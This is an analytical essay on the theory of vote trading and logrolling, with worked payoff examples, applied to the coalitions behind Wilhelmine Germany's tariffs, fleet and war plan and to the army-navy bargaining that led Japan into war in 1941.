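The formula takes the size of each project as fixed, but in Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen's model of distributive spending (1981), the sponsors choose it. Distributive spending goes to projects that benefit one district but that all districts pay for through taxes. In the model, each legislator wants to enlarge the local project until its last unit is worth no more to the district than the district's share of that unit's cost, so the projects are larger than they would be if each district paid for its own.

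Suppose A, B and C each have a project of size *s*, which is worth 12*s* − *s*² to its owner and costs 6 per unit. The group gains most when each project is size 3, worth 27 and costing 18. But an owner who pays only a third of the cost will choose size 5, which is worth 35 and costs 30. If all three do this, each gains 5 instead of 9. All three are part of the deal and do better than they would with no projects, but each would gain more if they could agree on smaller ones.

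### Why the bargain is unstable

The deal between A and B is easy to break. C can offer to vote for the base if A drops the protectorate. A would then get 7 instead of 2, and C would lose 3 instead of 8. But B and C both prefer no project to the base alone, so they could then vote the base down. With neither project approved, A and B would again prefer their original deal.

Political scientists call this a majority cycle. Whatever the three components decide, two of them prefer something else. Gordon Tullock, an early advocate of vote trading, had argued that trading would eliminate such cycles. As Casella and Macé recount, R. E. Park showed in 1967 why trading could not be relied on to produce an outcome that beats every alternative.

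Park argues that if an outcome goes against the wishes of the majority on any measure, a majority will prefer the outcome that changes only that measure. The only outcome that could beat every alternative is therefore the one in which each measure goes as the majority wishes, which is what happens without trading. If a majority prefers a deal to that outcome, then no outcome beats all the others, and there must be a cycle.

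The proof assumes that each voter's opinion of a measure does not depend on whether other measures pass. This holds in the example even though the costs interact, because A wants the base and opposes the protectorate whether or not the other project goes ahead. Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, considers the assumption implausible in many cases. A government might, for example, want a larger fleet only if it also acquires colonies to protect.

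Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, claimed that the conditions for vote trading and for majority cycles are logically equivalent. Miller showed that this is true for three voters and two bills but not for larger groups. In one of his examples, five voters face two bills, and two of them trade votes to get an outcome that they prefer and the other three dislike. There is no cycle, because a majority prefers the original outcome to every alternative. The trade succeeds only if the three losers keep voting as before. Two ministries could similarly take advantage of several others that do not coordinate.

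Majority deals are unstable whether or not they do harm, so a cycle may break up a useful bargain as easily as a harmful one. If the two projects together cost only 12, A and B would gain 6 each, C would lose 4 and the group as a whole would gain 8. C could still tempt A away, because A would get 7 from the base alone.

### What holds a harmful deal together

A harmful deal can last only if something stops its members from leaving. In a single pair of votes, A does best if B supports the base and A then votes against the protectorate. B has the same incentive to break the deal, and if both break it, neither project passes.

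Repeated votes can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose A and B face a similar pair of votes every year. If they keep trading, A gains 2 a year. If A cheats, it gains 7 once, but B stops trading and A gets nothing afterwards. Let *d* be the value to A of a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain now. Continued trading is worth 2/(1 − *d*) to A, which exceeds 7 when *d* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A component that expects to lose its position soon has a low *d*, which makes it an unreliable partner.

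Legislators can see from recorded votes whether a partner has kept a promise, but Guerrero and Matter note that they cannot publicly punish a breach of a deal they want to keep secret. Legislators therefore seem to rely on favours being returned over time. This may be one reason why Guerrero and Matter found more trading in the Senate, where members serve six-year terms.

Reciprocity works imperfectly even in simple settings. Casella and Macé describe laboratory experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which participants voted on one another's measures in sequence and approved the early ones more often than the later ones. A component whose measure comes last therefore has good reason to ask for a single vote on the whole package.

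A package prevents A from taking the base and then voting against the protectorate. But C could propose an amendment to remove the protectorate, and A would gain 5 by supporting it. The package holds only if party discipline or the rules of procedure prevent such amendments.

A firmer method is to transfer the power to decide. Riker and Brams assumed that voters physically exchange ballots. If A and B did this, A would hold two of the three votes on the base and B two of the three on the protectorate. C could no longer tempt A away, because A would have no vote left on the protectorate. Similarly, a government ministry that has given another ministry control over a decision has little left to trade on that decision.

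Foresight may also keep a coalition together without any formal commitment. If A accepts C's offer, B and C may then defeat the base, leaving A with 0 instead of 7. A cautious component might prefer to keep the 2 it already has. The cycle shows that a majority could always overturn the deal, but its members may not try because they fear what would happen next.

### How every member can lose

In Riker and Brams's example of the *vote-trading paradox*, three voters trade away six bills, and each voter's total payoff falls from 2 to 0. Each swap defeats two bills. The two voters who make the swap each gain 2, because each gives up a bill worth 2 to them to defeat one worth −4. The third voter valued both bills at 3 each, and so loses 6. Each voter takes part in two of the three swaps, gaining 4, and loses 6 from the other, for a net loss of 2.

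| Swap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C trade | −6 | +2 | +2 |
| A and B trade | +2 | +2 | −6 |
| A and C trade | +2 | −6 | +2 |
| All three swaps | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A voter who refuses to trade fares worse. If A stays out, B and C can still make their swap, and A falls from 2 to −4. Given what the others do, each voter gains by accepting any swap on offer, although all three would be better off if nobody traded. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which individually sensible choices produce a result everyone dislikes.

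The group does too little in this example, but reversing every sign makes it an example of doing too much. Each of the six bills becomes a foreign venture from which its sponsor gains 4 and the other two components lose 2 and 3. None would pass without trading. The same three swaps now pass all six, and every component ends at −2. A component that stayed out of the trading would end at −6. Trading favours can therefore lead a group to expand so much that every component loses, even if all of them know all the losses.

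The three could agree to undo the swaps, but Casella and Macé point out that the original position still offers the same profitable trades, so the sequence could start again. They also describe another path, on which trading ends. After their first swap, B and C make a second that brings each of them 1 more. In the original version of the example, B and C finish with 5 each and A with a loss of 8. This position is stable because no further trade would benefit everyone taking part.

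Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits society and that systematic trading is the danger. Their example does not support the claim about occasional trading, because each swap lowers the total by 2. Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that a similar paradox can arise even when decisions must be unanimous, so a stricter voting rule does not remove the danger.

Someone who controls the agenda can leave every voter worse off even if the voters don't trade votes. Casella and Macé report an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three voters and three measures. Each measure gives a different voter a gain of 3 and the other two a loss of 2 each. The measures would fail if voted on separately, and they would also fail as a single package because each voter would lose 1 overall.

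The agenda setter can still pass the whole programme by cutting each measure in half and writing three bills, each combining halves of two measures. Each bill gives two voters a gain of 0.5 and the third a loss of 2, so all three bills pass by two votes to one and every voter ends at −1. A head of government could use the same method to pass a large programme that the groups would reject as a whole, by presenting it as a series of bargains.

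Members can also lose because they underestimate the cost. Suppose that A and B expect the two projects to cost 24, but the foreign powers resist harder and the true cost is 36. A and B each end at −2, C loses 12 and the whole loses 16. A and B would have refused if they had known the true cost, because it is above the limit of 30.

This can happen without anyone lying. A's planners might correctly estimate that the base alone would cost 9, and B's planners the same for the protectorate. If A and B add the two figures, they will expect a cost of 18 and miss the conflict that arises only when the two projects are combined. Strategic myths can lower the estimate further. Better information would prevent this kind of loss, but it would not stop the swaps in the vote-trading paradox or persuade A and B to give up a deal that costs C 8.

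### The case for trading

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for logrolling in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "Simple Majority Voting", they argue that trading votes lets voters show how strongly they feel, which one vote per issue cannot do. When the majority cares at least as much as the minority, trading does not change the result.

Vote trading can therefore protect minorities. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a national referendum on whether to deny Southern Democrats access to free radio time. A majority of voters might approve, even though few felt strongly. Congress would never pass such a law, they argue, because the threatened members' supporters would offer their votes on other bills in exchange for votes against it.

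In another example, a hundred farmers in a township vote on each proposal to repair a local road and share the cost through a property tax. Only four or five farmers use any given road. If each farmer considers only his own interest in the road being voted on, no road ever gets repaired. With trading, a farmer can win repairs to his road by promising to support work on the roads of fifty others.

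Each farmer takes into account what his own bargains will cost him, but he also has to help pay for the bargains his neighbours make among themselves. As a result, the township maintains every road to a higher and more expensive standard than the farmers who live on it would rationally choose. A farmer who refuses to bargain and votes for whatever standard he thinks right for all roads gets no repairs and still pays the tax. A fixed coalition of 51 farmers could try to exploit the other 49, but the 49 could win over two of its members by promising them excellent roads.

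Buchanan and Tullock's own example includes overspending, a penalty for refusing to trade and an unstable majority. It supports the claim that some trading can be better than none, since a township without usable roads is badly off. It does not show that trading leads to the right amount of road repair, nor did they claim that it does.

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) reached a more favourable result than earlier theorists had expected. They proved that from any starting position, some sequence of trades leads to a point where no group wants to trade further. If groups of any size can trade, the outcome at that point is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If only pairs can trade, everyone may end up worse off, as in the vote-trading paradox.

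But Pareto optimality does little to protect outsiders. The deal over the base and the protectorate is Pareto optimal, because each of the other three outcomes would leave A or B worse off. Yet under that deal C loses 8 and the whole loses 4. The theorem rules out a stable common loss when everyone can negotiate together, but it still allows the kind of harm that matters most in Snyder's theory, where coalition members gain while the country loses.

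Casella and Palfrey also assume that trades are binding and that voters consider only the immediate result of each one. In the version that Casella and Macé review, looking further ahead makes matters worse, because trading may no longer have a stable end point. They caution that this result depends on how the theorist defines foresight.

In a laboratory test by Casella and Palfrey, more than two thirds of the positions at which participants stopped trading were stable. Participants generally acquired votes on the issues they cared about most, as the theory predicts. But many of their trades involved votes that could not change the result, perhaps because they wanted extra votes as a precaution. This is fair evidence about how people trade when someone guarantees the exchange, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they had to trust each other.

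Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, drops the assumption that voters know one another's preferences and assumes they know only how preferences are distributed in general. A voter who offers a trade therefore has to consider whether the partner really disagrees with him and whether either vote is likely to be decisive. Jones finds that trades usually reduce the group's total welfare, because they override majorities whose choice was better for the group overall. For some distributions of preferences, however, trading is very valuable.

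Casella and Macé conclude from the wider literature that trading votes for votes improves welfare only under restrictive assumptions. They see more promise in giving each voter a budget of votes to spread across several issues, with no trading between voters. Such a system might not protect C. If A and B each spent two votes on their own project and C cast one vote against each, both projects would pass two to one even though A and B had made no deal.

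The most favourable results involve payments as well as votes. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025) models a committee voting on a single reform whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Before the vote, members can promise one another payments that depend on the result. The reform passes if any group of members can coordinate and nobody can withdraw a promise without the recipient's consent.

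The model, applied to the base alone, implies that A would promise B and C a total of 6, leaving itself with 1. Paying B just over 3 would not be enough, because C could then offer B up to 3 to vote against the base. With payments of 6, the state gets the one project worth having, and nobody loses. Lazrak and Zhang find that there may be no stable result if members can withdraw their promises unilaterally.

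The model has only one reform. If there were a second project, A and B could threaten to pass both, and C would lose 8. C would then be willing to pay each of them 3 to abandon the deal, since it would lose only 6. This would prevent the conflict, but C would still be worse off because of the threat. Components might even start inventing aggressive projects in order to be paid to drop them.

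## Wilhelmine Germany: tariffs, the fleet and the war plan

Germany under Wilhelm II, emperor from 1888 to 1918, is one of Snyder's two cartelized systems. When Wilhelm came to the throne, France was the only great power firmly set against Germany. By 1914 Russia and Britain had joined France, and Germany's only dependable ally was Austria-Hungary. Snyder attributes the change to the separate programmes of three groups. Landowners got grain tariffs that antagonised Russia, heavy industry and the navy got a fleet that antagonised Britain, and the army got an offensive war plan that would bring most of Europe into any war against Germany. The blog post *Quote of the day* (2013) reprints Snyder's summary.

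### What each group wanted

The landowners were mostly Junkers, nobles with grain estates in eastern Prussia. They had favoured free trade until foreign grain began to undercut them in the 1870s. Heavy industry meant the coal and steel firms of the Ruhr. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office from 1897, became their patron. The army's General Staff planned its wars, while a separate War Ministry decided its size and equipment.

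| Group | What it wanted | What it disliked in the other programmes | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | High duties on foreign grain and low taxes on estates | The cost of the fleet | Higher grain tariffs in 1879, 1887 and 1902 |
| Heavy industry and the navy | Duties on foreign iron, orders for warships, and a fleet that could face Britain's | Dearer bread, which pushed up wages, and foreign retaliation against German exports | Navy laws in 1898 and 1900, with additions up to 1912 |
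| Army | A quick, decisive offensive and, for the General Staff, more troops | A fleet that took money from the army | Freedom to plan the war, but few extra troops before 1912 |

These dislikes matter because a landowner's vote for a fleet he didn't want may have been part of a trade, whereas his vote for a grain tariff shows only his own interest.

### Tariffs and battleships

Germany introduced high tariffs in 1879 and raised the grain duties again in 1887. In *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, Solingen (2014) reports that Russia, which sold much of its grain to Germany, saw the 1887 increase as an economic declaration of war. Trade suffered in both directions. German exports to Russia fell from 215 million marks in 1880 to 124 million in 1887, according to a government memorandum cited by Torp (2010) in *The “Coalition of ‘Rye and Iron’” under the Pressure of Globalization*.

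Leo von Caprivi, chancellor from 1890 to 1894, lowered grain duties in exchange for better access to foreign markets for German manufactures. Landowners founded the Agrarian League in 1893 to fight him, and their campaign helped end his chancellorship. In 1897 the finance minister Johannes von Miquel began *Sammlungspolitik*, a policy of rallying landowners and heavy industry behind protective tariffs and against the Social Democrats, the growing workers' party.

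Tirpitz's first Navy Law followed in 1898. It set the fleet at nineteen battleships, with automatic replacement after 25 years. His second law, in 1900, doubled the number to thirty-eight. According to Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, Tirpitz succeeded because he presented his programme in stages, since asking for everything at once would have offended the Reichstag, the elected parliament, and provoked a crisis with Britain. A third law added six large cruisers in 1906. A fourth, in 1908, raised the building rate from three capital ships a year to four, and the annual naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million.

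Tirpitz wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would have a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea. He reasoned that Britain would not risk its navy against such a fleet and would therefore have to accept Germany as an equal world power, according to Dirk Bönker's encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Britain built more ships instead. By the outbreak of war, it had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, while Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British number.

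Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow secured a new tariff with higher grain duties in 1902. Germany still needed Russia to accept it in a trade treaty, and Russia did so when its war with Japan in 1904 and 1905 left it short of money. Petersson (2006), reviewing Cornelius Torp's *Die Herausforderung der Globalisierung*, reports Torp's view that Germany could not otherwise have kept both its grain duties and good terms for its exports to Russia.

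### How well the dates fit

Germany's encirclement came in three steps. France and Russia completed an alliance in January 1894, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Not every step followed the German programme that supposedly caused it, which somewhat weakens Snyder's account.

The Franco-Russian alliance came eight years before Bülow's tariff. The tariff increase of 1887 may have contributed to the alliance, but France and Russia completed it only weeks before Caprivi signed a treaty that lowered the duties on Russian grain. This timing suggests that tariffs were not Russia's main grievance.

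The German fleet probably did more to keep Britain in the opposing camp than to bring it there. Bönker finds that British officials soon noticed the fleet's anti-British purpose, but until well after 1906 their shipbuilding responded mainly to France and Russia. Germany became their chief concern after Japan had destroyed Russia's fleet and Britain had begun to settle its disputes with its old rivals.

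That still did Germany serious harm, as the industrial figures show. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that in 1913 Germany produced 14.8 per cent of the world's manufactures and Austria-Hungary 4.4 per cent, while France produced 6.1 per cent and Russia 8.2 per cent. Germany and its ally thus had 19.2 per cent against 14.3 per cent for France and Russia. Britain's 13.6 per cent raised the opposing total to 27.9 per cent. Germany could reasonably hope to defeat France and Russia, but if Britain joined them, it would face a coalition with about 45 per cent more industry than its own side.

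### Did industry buy the fleet with grain tariffs?

The German historian Eckart Kehr gave the classic account of a bargain between industry and landowners in *Battleship Building and Party Politics* (1930). In his version, industry got the fleet and an ambitious overseas policy, while the landowners got tariffs and kept their political dominance. The Centre, a Catholic party whose votes were needed for both the fleet and the tariffs, gained a commanding position in the Reichstag.

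Solingen builds this exchange into a wider theory, which divides political coalitions into those that depend on foreign trade and those that depend on protection, state spending and nationalism. Germany's ruling coalition was close to the second type. It benefited from tension abroad, which justified tariffs and armaments and weakened rivals such as exporters and Social Democrats. Similar coalitions in Russia, Austria-Hungary and Serbia strengthened one another's case for arming. Solingen claims only that Germany's coalition made war more likely than a different coalition would have in the same international position, not that it alone explains the war.

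Her evidence for the fleet-for-tariffs exchange comes from Kehr, so it does not independently confirm his account. When she describes the exchange, she dates both the tariff and the second Navy Law to 1900, although elsewhere she correctly dates the tariff to 1902. The dates matter because the landowners would have had to support the fleet first and trust industry to support the tariff more than two years later.

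The parties closest to the landowners and heavy industry could not have passed either measure alone. After the 1893 election, the two conservative parties and the National Liberals held 153 of the Reichstag's 397 seats, so they needed the Centre, which had 96. The first Navy Law passed by 212 votes to 139, with most of the Centre in favour. After the 1898 election, the same three parties had 125 seats and the Centre had 102. The tariff passed by 202 votes to 100, again with the Centre's support. The Centre had its own reasons to back the tariff, since many of its voters were Catholic farmers.

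The landowners' own representatives did not treat the tariff as a reward either. *Legislative Behavior in the German Reichstag, 1898–1906* (1981) found that the Conservatives split over it because the Agrarian League, whose supporters thought the new duties were still too low, refused to compromise. It also found that a deputy's party strongly predicted his recorded votes, even after allowing for his occupation. Any bargain between landowners and steelmakers therefore had to go through party leaders who also had other voters to satisfy.

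Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey analysed four Reichstag votes on tariffs between 1879 and 1902 in *Parties and interests in the ‘marriage of iron and rye’* (1998). She found that the influence of party and of constituents' economic interests changed over time, so neither explains the coalition equally well throughout the period. But tariff votes cannot show whether anyone supported the fleet in exchange for tariffs. To establish that, historians would need evidence of deputies who disliked the fleet but voted for it on condition that others supported the grain duties.

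In a 1974 article on the first Navy Law, Geoff Eley argued against Kehr that Miquel's rally of landowners and industrialists was a separate policy from the naval programme. The rally was about economic protection. The navy had different supporters, and pressing for it risked dividing the people Miquel wanted to unite. Richard J. Evans' *Imperial Germany 1890-1914*, a set of lecture notes, goes further and finds no evidence of an alliance of "iron and rye" behind either the Navy Law of 1898 or the tariff of 1902. Evans also rejects the idea that elites manufactured popular nationalism, arguing that the Navy League and similar associations organised themselves from below and pressed the government to do more.

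The fleet also had a foreign-policy rationale that did not depend on landowners. According to Schools History's *David Kaiser on the aims of German expansionism*, when Bülow introduced the second Navy Law in December 1899, he argued that Germany must not be left behind while others divided up the weaker empires. Bülow often cited the Spanish-American War of 1898. Grimmer-Solem (2019), in *The High Seas Fleet and Power Politics*, adds that Germany's weakness in the diplomacy of 1898 and in a dispute over Samoa showed how little it could achieve with a small navy. These arguments appealed to many middle-class voters who had no financial stake in shipbuilding.

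According to Petersson, Torp explains the tariff differently, seeing Bülow's "middle line" as an attempt to calm a dangerous domestic conflict rather than a plan to unite landowners and heavy industry. The landowners demanded much higher duties, Germany needed trade treaties as an exporter, and the Social Democrats were winning votes by promising cheap food. Bülow gave the landowners enough to get the law passed but resisted their most extreme demands. Torp considers the grain duties economically harmful but politically necessary compensation for people who were losing from world trade, and he notes that German protection remained moderate by international standards. Petersson doubts this favourable judgement, partly because it makes the Junkers look like ordinary victims of globalisation.

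The landowners and heavy industry bargained over the tariff. Solingen reports that dissatisfied landowners threatened to support lower duties on industrial goods unless industrialists accepted higher duties on grain. Torp cites newspaper articles from the spring of 1902 on lowering industrial duties, and an earlier one headlined "The alliance of the free traders with the agrarians". This is good evidence of logrolling, since each side needed the other's help to protect its own prices. But they were trading one tariff for another, and the bargain did not include the fleet.

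Revenue linked the tariffs to the fleet more loosely. Solingen estimates that grain tariffs supplied about 47 per cent of the imperial government's revenue from the 1890s. Landowners could tolerate battleships while consumers paid for them through dearer bread. In 1909, the Conservatives defeated Bülow's proposed inheritance tax, which would have reached their estates. This behaviour fits a tacit bargain, but it also fits a group that simply put up with the fleet as long as it cost them little.

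### The army's war plan

Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, set out his plan in a December 1905 memorandum. The main German force would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, bypass the French border fortresses and destroy the French army in about forty days. It would then turn east against Russia. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, removed the Netherlands from the plan so that Germany could trade through a neutral country during a blockade. He kept the route through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had promised to protect. In 1913 he stopped preparing a separate deployment against Russia, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France.

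Oliver Stein argues in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* that chancellors kept firm control of the army's budget and rejected the General Staff's repeated calls for preventive war. He disputes older histories that blamed soldiers who escaped political control. But the chancellors failed to insist on an alternative to the General Staff's operational plans. They explicitly approved those plans, and so accepted that the General Staff would decide how a war began.

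There is no sign that the chancellors gave this kind of approval to win the army's support for tariffs or battleships, or that the General Staff could have offered much in return. Stein describes the General Staff as the weakest military authority in peacetime. If there was a trade, the army did badly from it, because spending on the fleet left the army with less money for over a decade. In the 1890s Germany's standing army was smaller than France's, although Germany's population was one and a half times as large.

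The plan also had a military origin. The elder Moltke, who was chief of staff two chiefs before Schlieffen, had considered a war on two fronts inevitable since the 1870s, long before Tirpitz's navy or Bülow's tariff. Kehr had argued that the army's leaders mainly wanted to protect the social order from socialism, but Stein considers such domestic explanations often exaggerated. He cites Dieter Storz's international comparison, which found that German commanders concentrated on military efficiency. Even the War Ministry had a professional reason to resist a larger army, since successive ministers feared that hastily trained reserves would weaken the regular troops.

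Nevertheless, the plan made the other programmes more dangerous. It turned a conflict with Russia into an invasion of Belgium and France, and Bönker finds that fear of the German fleet influenced Britain's decision to fight over that invasion. Without the fleet, Britain might have worried less about a German victory on the continent, and its government would have found it harder to win support for war if Germany had not marched through Belgium. Tirpitz and Schlieffen had each planned for his own service, and Stein finds no preparations for cooperation between the army and the navy. Only the emperor had the authority to coordinate them, and he lacked the ability to do it.

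### Mearsheimer's calculated risk

John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, explains Germany's decision to go to war without appealing to strategic myths. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), as quoted in the discussion under *Quote of the day*, he calls it "a calculated risk" that almost succeeded. On this reading, Germany was strong enough to try to dominate Europe and had reason to act before it lost the chance, so its leaders could have understood the danger and still chosen war.

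Evidence about what German leaders expected supports him. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), Keir Lieber argues from newly available documents that they went to war "with eyes wide open" and knew it would probably be long and bloody. If so, they did not need the illusion of a short war to find the attack attractive. Stein is more cautious. Schlieffen expected to beat France within weeks, and many in the War Ministry agreed that modern economies could not sustain a long war. The younger Moltke came to expect a long war and tried to build up supplies, but the War Ministry blocked him.

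The General Staff also had a reason to hurry, because it calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any chance of winning. At a meeting with the emperor in December 1912, Moltke said that war was inevitable and should come "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz asked for a delay of about eighteen months because the navy was not ready.

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same decade. When the emperor asked the banker Max Warburg in June 1914 about a preventive war against Russia, Warburg replied that Germany would grow stronger with every year of peace. Warburg's business depended on peace, and Moltke's profession inclined him to count Russian divisions. Snyder looks for this pattern, in which people's beliefs follow their position, but it does not establish which of them was right.

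Germany's earlier choices are harder for Mearsheimer to explain. A government preparing to dominate the continent should have put its money into the army, yet for more than ten years Germany favoured a fleet that could not help it defeat France or Russia. Such a government should also have preferred to fight in 1905, when defeat and revolution had crippled Russia. Schlieffen called for war that year, and Stein thinks this probably led to his dismissal.

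Germany's persistence with the fleet is the best evidence for Snyder's argument. In December 1908 Britain told Germany that it planned to build more capital ships the next year, but might build fewer if Germany slowed down. A week later, Sondhaus recounts, Bülow proposed cutting German construction from four ships a year to three, and Tirpitz called the idea a humiliation. From 1909 Britain built so many ships that Germany could not keep up. Most of the civilian foreign-policy elite wanted better relations with Britain. Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted an agreement when the British war minister Richard Haldane visited Berlin in February 1912, but Tirpitz helped to prevent one and obtained another navy law that year. A calculating state would have abandoned the fleet once it failed to deter Britain. Germany kept building, as we would expect of a state in which an admiral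 could veto the alternative.

Mearsheimer and Snyder partly explain different decisions. A realist such as Mearsheimer can explain why leaders who already felt surrounded gambled in 1914, especially after the army laws of 1912 and 1913 had shifted spending back to land forces. Snyder better explains why Germany had spent the previous fifteen years making its position worse. The evidence of Moltke's private gloom favours Mearsheimer on the July crisis.

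### More compounding than trading

There is good evidence of compounding. The army would have preferred fewer ships, the landowners would not accept taxes on their estates to pay for them, and Tirpitz did not want a war in 1912. Two chancellors tried to reduce the naval rivalry. The combination of high grain duties, a fleet aimed at Britain and an invasion route through Belgium went further than any of these people would have gone alone. This is overshoot, but not sole control, since Moltke wanted a war and would presumably have started one if the decision had been his.

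The evidence for trading is much narrower. Landowners and heavy industry bargained over tariffs and may have had a tacit understanding about the fleet, but historians have not found an explicit exchange of grain duties for battleships. The tariffs and the fleet each depended on the Centre Party for a parliamentary majority, while the war plan did not require one.

This suggests a change to Snyder's mechanism. Groups have to bargain for one another's support only when each can block the others. The General Staff could commit Germany to invading Belgium without persuading landowners or shipbuilders, and the navy could spoil an agreement with Britain that the chancellor wanted. Ending the bargaining over tariffs would not have removed either power. Germany also lacked a body with the authority to compare the three programmes and reject some of them.

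## Japan's path to war in 1941

Japan is Snyder's other cartelized system. In December 1941 it attacked the United States and Britain, although its army was still fighting in China and the chief of its naval staff had told the emperor that he doubted Japan could win decisively. Historians can follow the bargaining between Japan's army and navy more closely than they can follow Germany's, because the two services agreed on joint policy papers at each stage.

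### Two services and no referee

Japan's constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces. In practice, the chiefs of the army and navy general staffs exercised it separately, and both could report to him without going through the prime minister. The army and navy ministers sat in the cabinet, and from 1936 they had to be serving officers. A service could therefore bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to nominate another. The army brought down Prime Minister Mitsumasa Yonai this way in July 1940, according to *Fourth Year of the China Incident (1940)*, one of a series of histories that former Japanese officers helped prepare for the American occupation authorities. Prime ministers could not dismiss ministers, so when Yonai's successor, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to remove his foreign minister in July 1941, the whole cabinet had to resign.

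Service chiefs and ministers settled important questions in liaison conferences, and a formal conference before the emperor then ratified the result. The emperor had the authority to choose between the services, but by custom he approved what they had agreed. Even the final war plan did not provide for a unified command. Morton explains in *Japan's Decision for War* that army and fleet commanders made a separate agreement for each operation.

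The services also prepared for different enemies, the army mainly for the Soviet Union and the navy for the United States. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another of the postwar histories, the two staffs could never agree on which enemy came first, so all attempts at a large-scale revision of the national defence doctrine failed. They did agree that Japan should fight only one country at a time.

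### What the rival explanations predict

Besides logrolling, historians have offered at least four explanations of how these services went to war with the United States. Atsushi Moriyama's 2012 book on the decision for war emphasises evasion by the services, whose policy papers set their incompatible positions side by side and put off the choice between them. Other historians stress the colonels and naval captains who drafted the papers and pushed their superiors towards war. In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Scott Sagan argues that Japan's leaders made a reasoned choice between two terrible options after the United States cut off their oil. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the policy to officers who had studied Germany's defeat in the First World War and concluded that Japan must control its own raw materials (autarky).

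These explanations lead to different expectations about who gave way to whom.

| Explanation | Expected concessions |
|---|---|
| Logrolling | Each service accepts an aim it dislikes in return for support for its own |
| Evasion | Neither service gives up anything, and they go on arguing about what the agreed text means |
| Pressure from middle-ranking officers | Senior officers give way to their own staffs, so the services need not trade |
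| Forced choice | The important concessions follow the embargo, as both services see the oil running down |
| Faith in autarky | The services have little to concede, because both want the resources and differ only over method |

### North and south in 1936

In the mid-1930s Japan left the treaties that had limited its fleet, and the navy began to expand. The navy had long been interested in Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. Aizawa argues in *Japan and the Tripartite Pact* that it now made its doctrine of southward expansion more aggressive to justify building more ships. In 1936 a navy committee proposed to hold Japan's position in the north and advance in the south, at first through trade and emigration, while preparing for possible war with Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. Kanji Ishihara, who headed the operations section of the Army General Staff, wanted instead to put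 preparations for war with the Soviet Union ahead of everything else.

In August 1936 the government decided that Japan would both secure its foothold on the Asian continent and expand into the southern seas. A revised defence policy that year added Britain to the list of hypothetical enemies, which already included the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

This was probably an exchange, since each service gained an official aim that supported its budget and accepted the other's aim, which competed for the same money and steel. The government went on to pay for both programmes, which supports this reading, although the wording alone would fit the evasion account equally well. Morton reports that military spending rose sharply from 1936, that the army grew from 20 divisions to 50 by 1941, and that the navy passed a million tons of combat ships by 1940. The 1936 bargain cannot explain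 all of this growth, because much of the army's expansion must have come from the war with China, which began in July 1937.

### Why the navy accepted the German alliance

The China war gave the army first claim on money, materials and men. In May and June 1940, Germany defeated the Netherlands and France, leaving their Asian colonies almost undefended. On 4 July, army officers brought the naval staff a draft policy that called for an alliance with Germany and Italy and an advance to the south. The navy welcomed the direction but objected to the use of force. It also suspected that the army wanted to get out of China by making large concessions there and then shift responsibility for the military effort to the navy.

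The paper that the government and the service chiefs approved on 27 July allowed for both the army's view and the navy's. Japan would use force in the south if circumstances allowed, would limit the fighting to Britain "insofar as possible", and would avoid war with the United States while accepting worse relations with it. The army thought that Japan could fight Britain alone. The navy believed that a war with Britain would bring in the United States, and it listed the conditions under which Japan should fight, including a complete American embargo. According to *Fourth Year of the China Incident (1940)*, the two ministers found that they disagreed completely when they discussed the policy. The paper mostly evaded the disagreement, although it gave the navy the southward direction it had wanted since 1936.

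The navy came under more pressure over a proposed alliance with Germany. In 1939 its leaders opposed the alliance so firmly that they installed machine guns in the Navy Department when rumours spread that army troops would occupy it. But in September 1940 the navy agreed to the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy.

The navy's interest in its budget is one explanation. In January 1946 Koshiro Oikawa, who had been navy minister when Japan signed the pact, met other admirals and about twenty former officials to work out why the navy had consented. They recalled that the navy had hoped to regain first claim on resources if the government adopted its southern policy. They also recalled the army's argument that a navy unwilling to fight Britain and the United States needed neither money nor materials. The army pressed the navy to state openly whether it could win. The navy preferred to call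 such a war "inadvisable" rather than admit that it would lose.

Sadao Asada makes a similar argument in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), a history of the navy's policy towards the United States. For decades the navy had claimed steel, oil and money on the grounds that it might have to fight the American fleet. Its leaders would have undermined that claim if they had said the navy could not fight the Americans.

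The navy leaders' statements to different audiences in September 1940 fit this explanation. Prince Fushimi, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan must avoid war with the United States and that he could not estimate the chances of victory. Oikawa told the Privy Council, a body of senior advisers to the emperor, that Japan had a good chance of winning if it acted quickly. The statements do not quite contradict each other, because the navy was confident of winning an early decisive battle but had little confidence in a long war. However, Oikawa emphasised the navy's confidence in an early victory, which justified its fleet.

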